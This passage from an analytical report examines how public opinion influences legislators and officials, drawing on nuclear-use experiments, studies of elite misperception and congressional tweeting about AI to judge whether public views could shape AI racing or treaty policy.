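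The researchers found contact details for 288 people, and 87 of them answered. Only about a quarter of the respondents were sitting members, although 43% had been ministers or deputy ministers. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample is so small. If answers to a yes-or-no question split evenly, the standard error of the effect would be about 11 percentage points.

A later experiment makes the result more believable. *Atomic Responsiveness* reports that news of public support also made British parliamentarians and American and British government employees more willing to recommend using nuclear weapons against a country that had none. Among the parliamentarians, 35% were likely to recommend a nuclear strike on Iran after a chemical attack when told the public was in favour, and 19% when told it was opposed, another 16-point difference.

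These experiments described overwhelming majorities, and AI messages don't produce swings like that. The two Knesset scenarios differed by at least 50 points of public support, so each point moved legislators by at most about a third of a point. Zhang and Dafoe's war-risk article cut agreement with military AI investment from 49% to 46%. If the same ratio held for AI and the whole public had read the article, the effect on legislators' support would be about

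$$\frac{16}{50} \times 3 \approx 1 \text{ percentage point}$$

This is only a rough guide, since legislators may care more about which side has a majority than about how large it is. The Knesset scenarios also included protests and letters, which may have mattered more than the poll. If they did, a message that gets a few thousand people to contact their representatives could influence policy more than one that slightly changes the opinions of millions.

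In *Atomic Responsiveness*, public opinion had a weaker effect on decisions about whether to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Officials may listen to voters less when security concerns seem to leave little choice. If so, voters would have the least influence over AI policy when officials believe China is about to gain a decisive advantage.

The nuclear experiment is also relevant to whether talk of an AI race is self-fulfilling. American and British participants thought India's nuclear threats were more credible when the Indian public supported using the weapons, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025). Chinese officials who saw polls showing that Americans wanted to race might expect the United States to do so, whatever Washington intended. But the experiment did not test how Chinese officials judge the United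 States.

Voters can also influence policy by choosing different politicians. Tomz and colleagues asked Israelis and Americans to judge parties or candidates with randomly varied features. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic or religious policy did, and far more than a politician's gender, race or experience. Voters in both countries are familiar with hawks and doves, but AI policy is a newer issue. A poll in which 71% prefer candidates who support stricter guardrails doesn't show how many would vote for one whose tax policy they disliked.

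### Officials often misjudge what the public wants

The researchers in these experiments told legislators what the public thought. In practice, legislators have to find out or guess, and American foreign policy elites have consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Kertzer and colleagues found this by comparing 4,852 elites with 13,687 members of the public on 24 questions asked between 2004 and 2024.

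Elites also underestimated how much a message changes public opinion. In the experiment about the invasion in Africa, NATO's support raised the public's approval of the mission by 19 points, but elites' estimates of that approval by only 4. A frame could therefore change public opinion on AI without changing what officials believe it to be, and public opinion can constrain officials only through those beliefs.

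If officials hold the same stereotype about AI, they will underestimate public support for international agreements. Campaigners for a treaty might then gain more by showing legislators existing polls than by trying to persuade more voters. No study seems to have asked officials to estimate public opinion on AI or tested what happens when they learn what the public actually thinks.

### Public discussion of AI and attention in Congress

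When the public tweeted more about AI, members of Congress did too, but the pattern was clear only for AI in general and for its economic promise. Schiff compared about 4.9 million public tweets tagged #AI with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to identify three frames, which were innovation (AI's economic promise), ethics, and competition (mostly with China). The table shows how many more tweets members of Congress sent in weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher.

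| Topic | Usual number a week | Increase | Percentage increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

Congress appeared to influence the public much less, with increases of 1% to 3%. A second analysis, of whether tweets in one week predicted those in later weeks, gave much the same pattern.

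Schiff warns against reading these links as cause and effect. A major AI announcement could prompt both citizens and politicians to talk about AI in the same week, and they would probably talk more about innovation than ethics. People who use an #AI hashtag also differ from the general public, and many presumably work in the industry.

The contrast between the frames is also weaker than it looks. The gap between the innovation and ethics estimates could be due to chance. Congress tweeted about competition less than once a week, and the p-value implies that the true change could be anything from a moderate fall to a rise of about 25%. So the study doesn't establish that Congress ignores the public on China.

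The competition frame grew in Congress without any visible push from the public. Its share of congressional AI tweets rose from almost nothing to about a quarter over three years. Schiff suggests that politicians may look to experts on military and geopolitical questions. If they do, talk of an AI race spreads from Washington to the public more than the reverse, and experiments on citizens mainly test whether voters will accept a policy that officials already favour.

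Like the clicks on emails to state legislators, these tweets measure attention, not support. The data end in 2019, when AI was a minor issue for most voters. By the 2026 midterms, pollsters were asking about AI alongside the usual campaign issues, which gives politicians more reason to listen to voters' views on it.

### Which AI results probably carry over

The result most likely to hold for decision-makers is that people can support racing and cooperation at the same time. Most of IST's security professionals favoured arms control for AI weapons even though many worried about falling behind.

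Zhang and Dafoe's nationalist article would probably fail to persuade officials too, because they have heard its argument more often than the public has. News that a rival is building autonomous weapons raised Americans' support for building them, but it would probably affect defence officials less, since they already know about many foreign programmes. Legislators who rarely deal with defence could react much as the public does.

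The effect of catastrophe warnings on decision-makers is harder to predict. Most of IST's respondents had already worked on AI policy or risk, so another warning about extinction would probably change few of their minds. They might respond more to evidence that a particular agreement could work, because many doubted that international coordination would be effective.

The percentages in public polls don't apply to decision-makers at all. In one poll, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast. Whether this view restrains officials depends on whether they know voters hold it and fear the consequences of ignoring it.

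Because advanced AI is new, a senator with no technical training may know little more about it than an interested voter does, and has no decades-old doctrine to fall back on, as there is for nuclear weapons. That should narrow the gap between how officials and the public react. But the most capable AI systems are complicated and partly secret, so the few officials who receive company briefings and intelligence reports could know far more than everyone else. The gap may therefore be small for most legislators and large for the specialists who advise the president, and it will probably grow as governments hire more of those specialists.

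Voters may also have more power over cooperation than over racing. A president can tighten export controls or redirect military research with little public debate, whereas a treaty with China would need a two-thirds Senate vote. A president could sign a less formal agreement without that vote, but a successor could cancel it as easily, so a lasting deal would still need public support.
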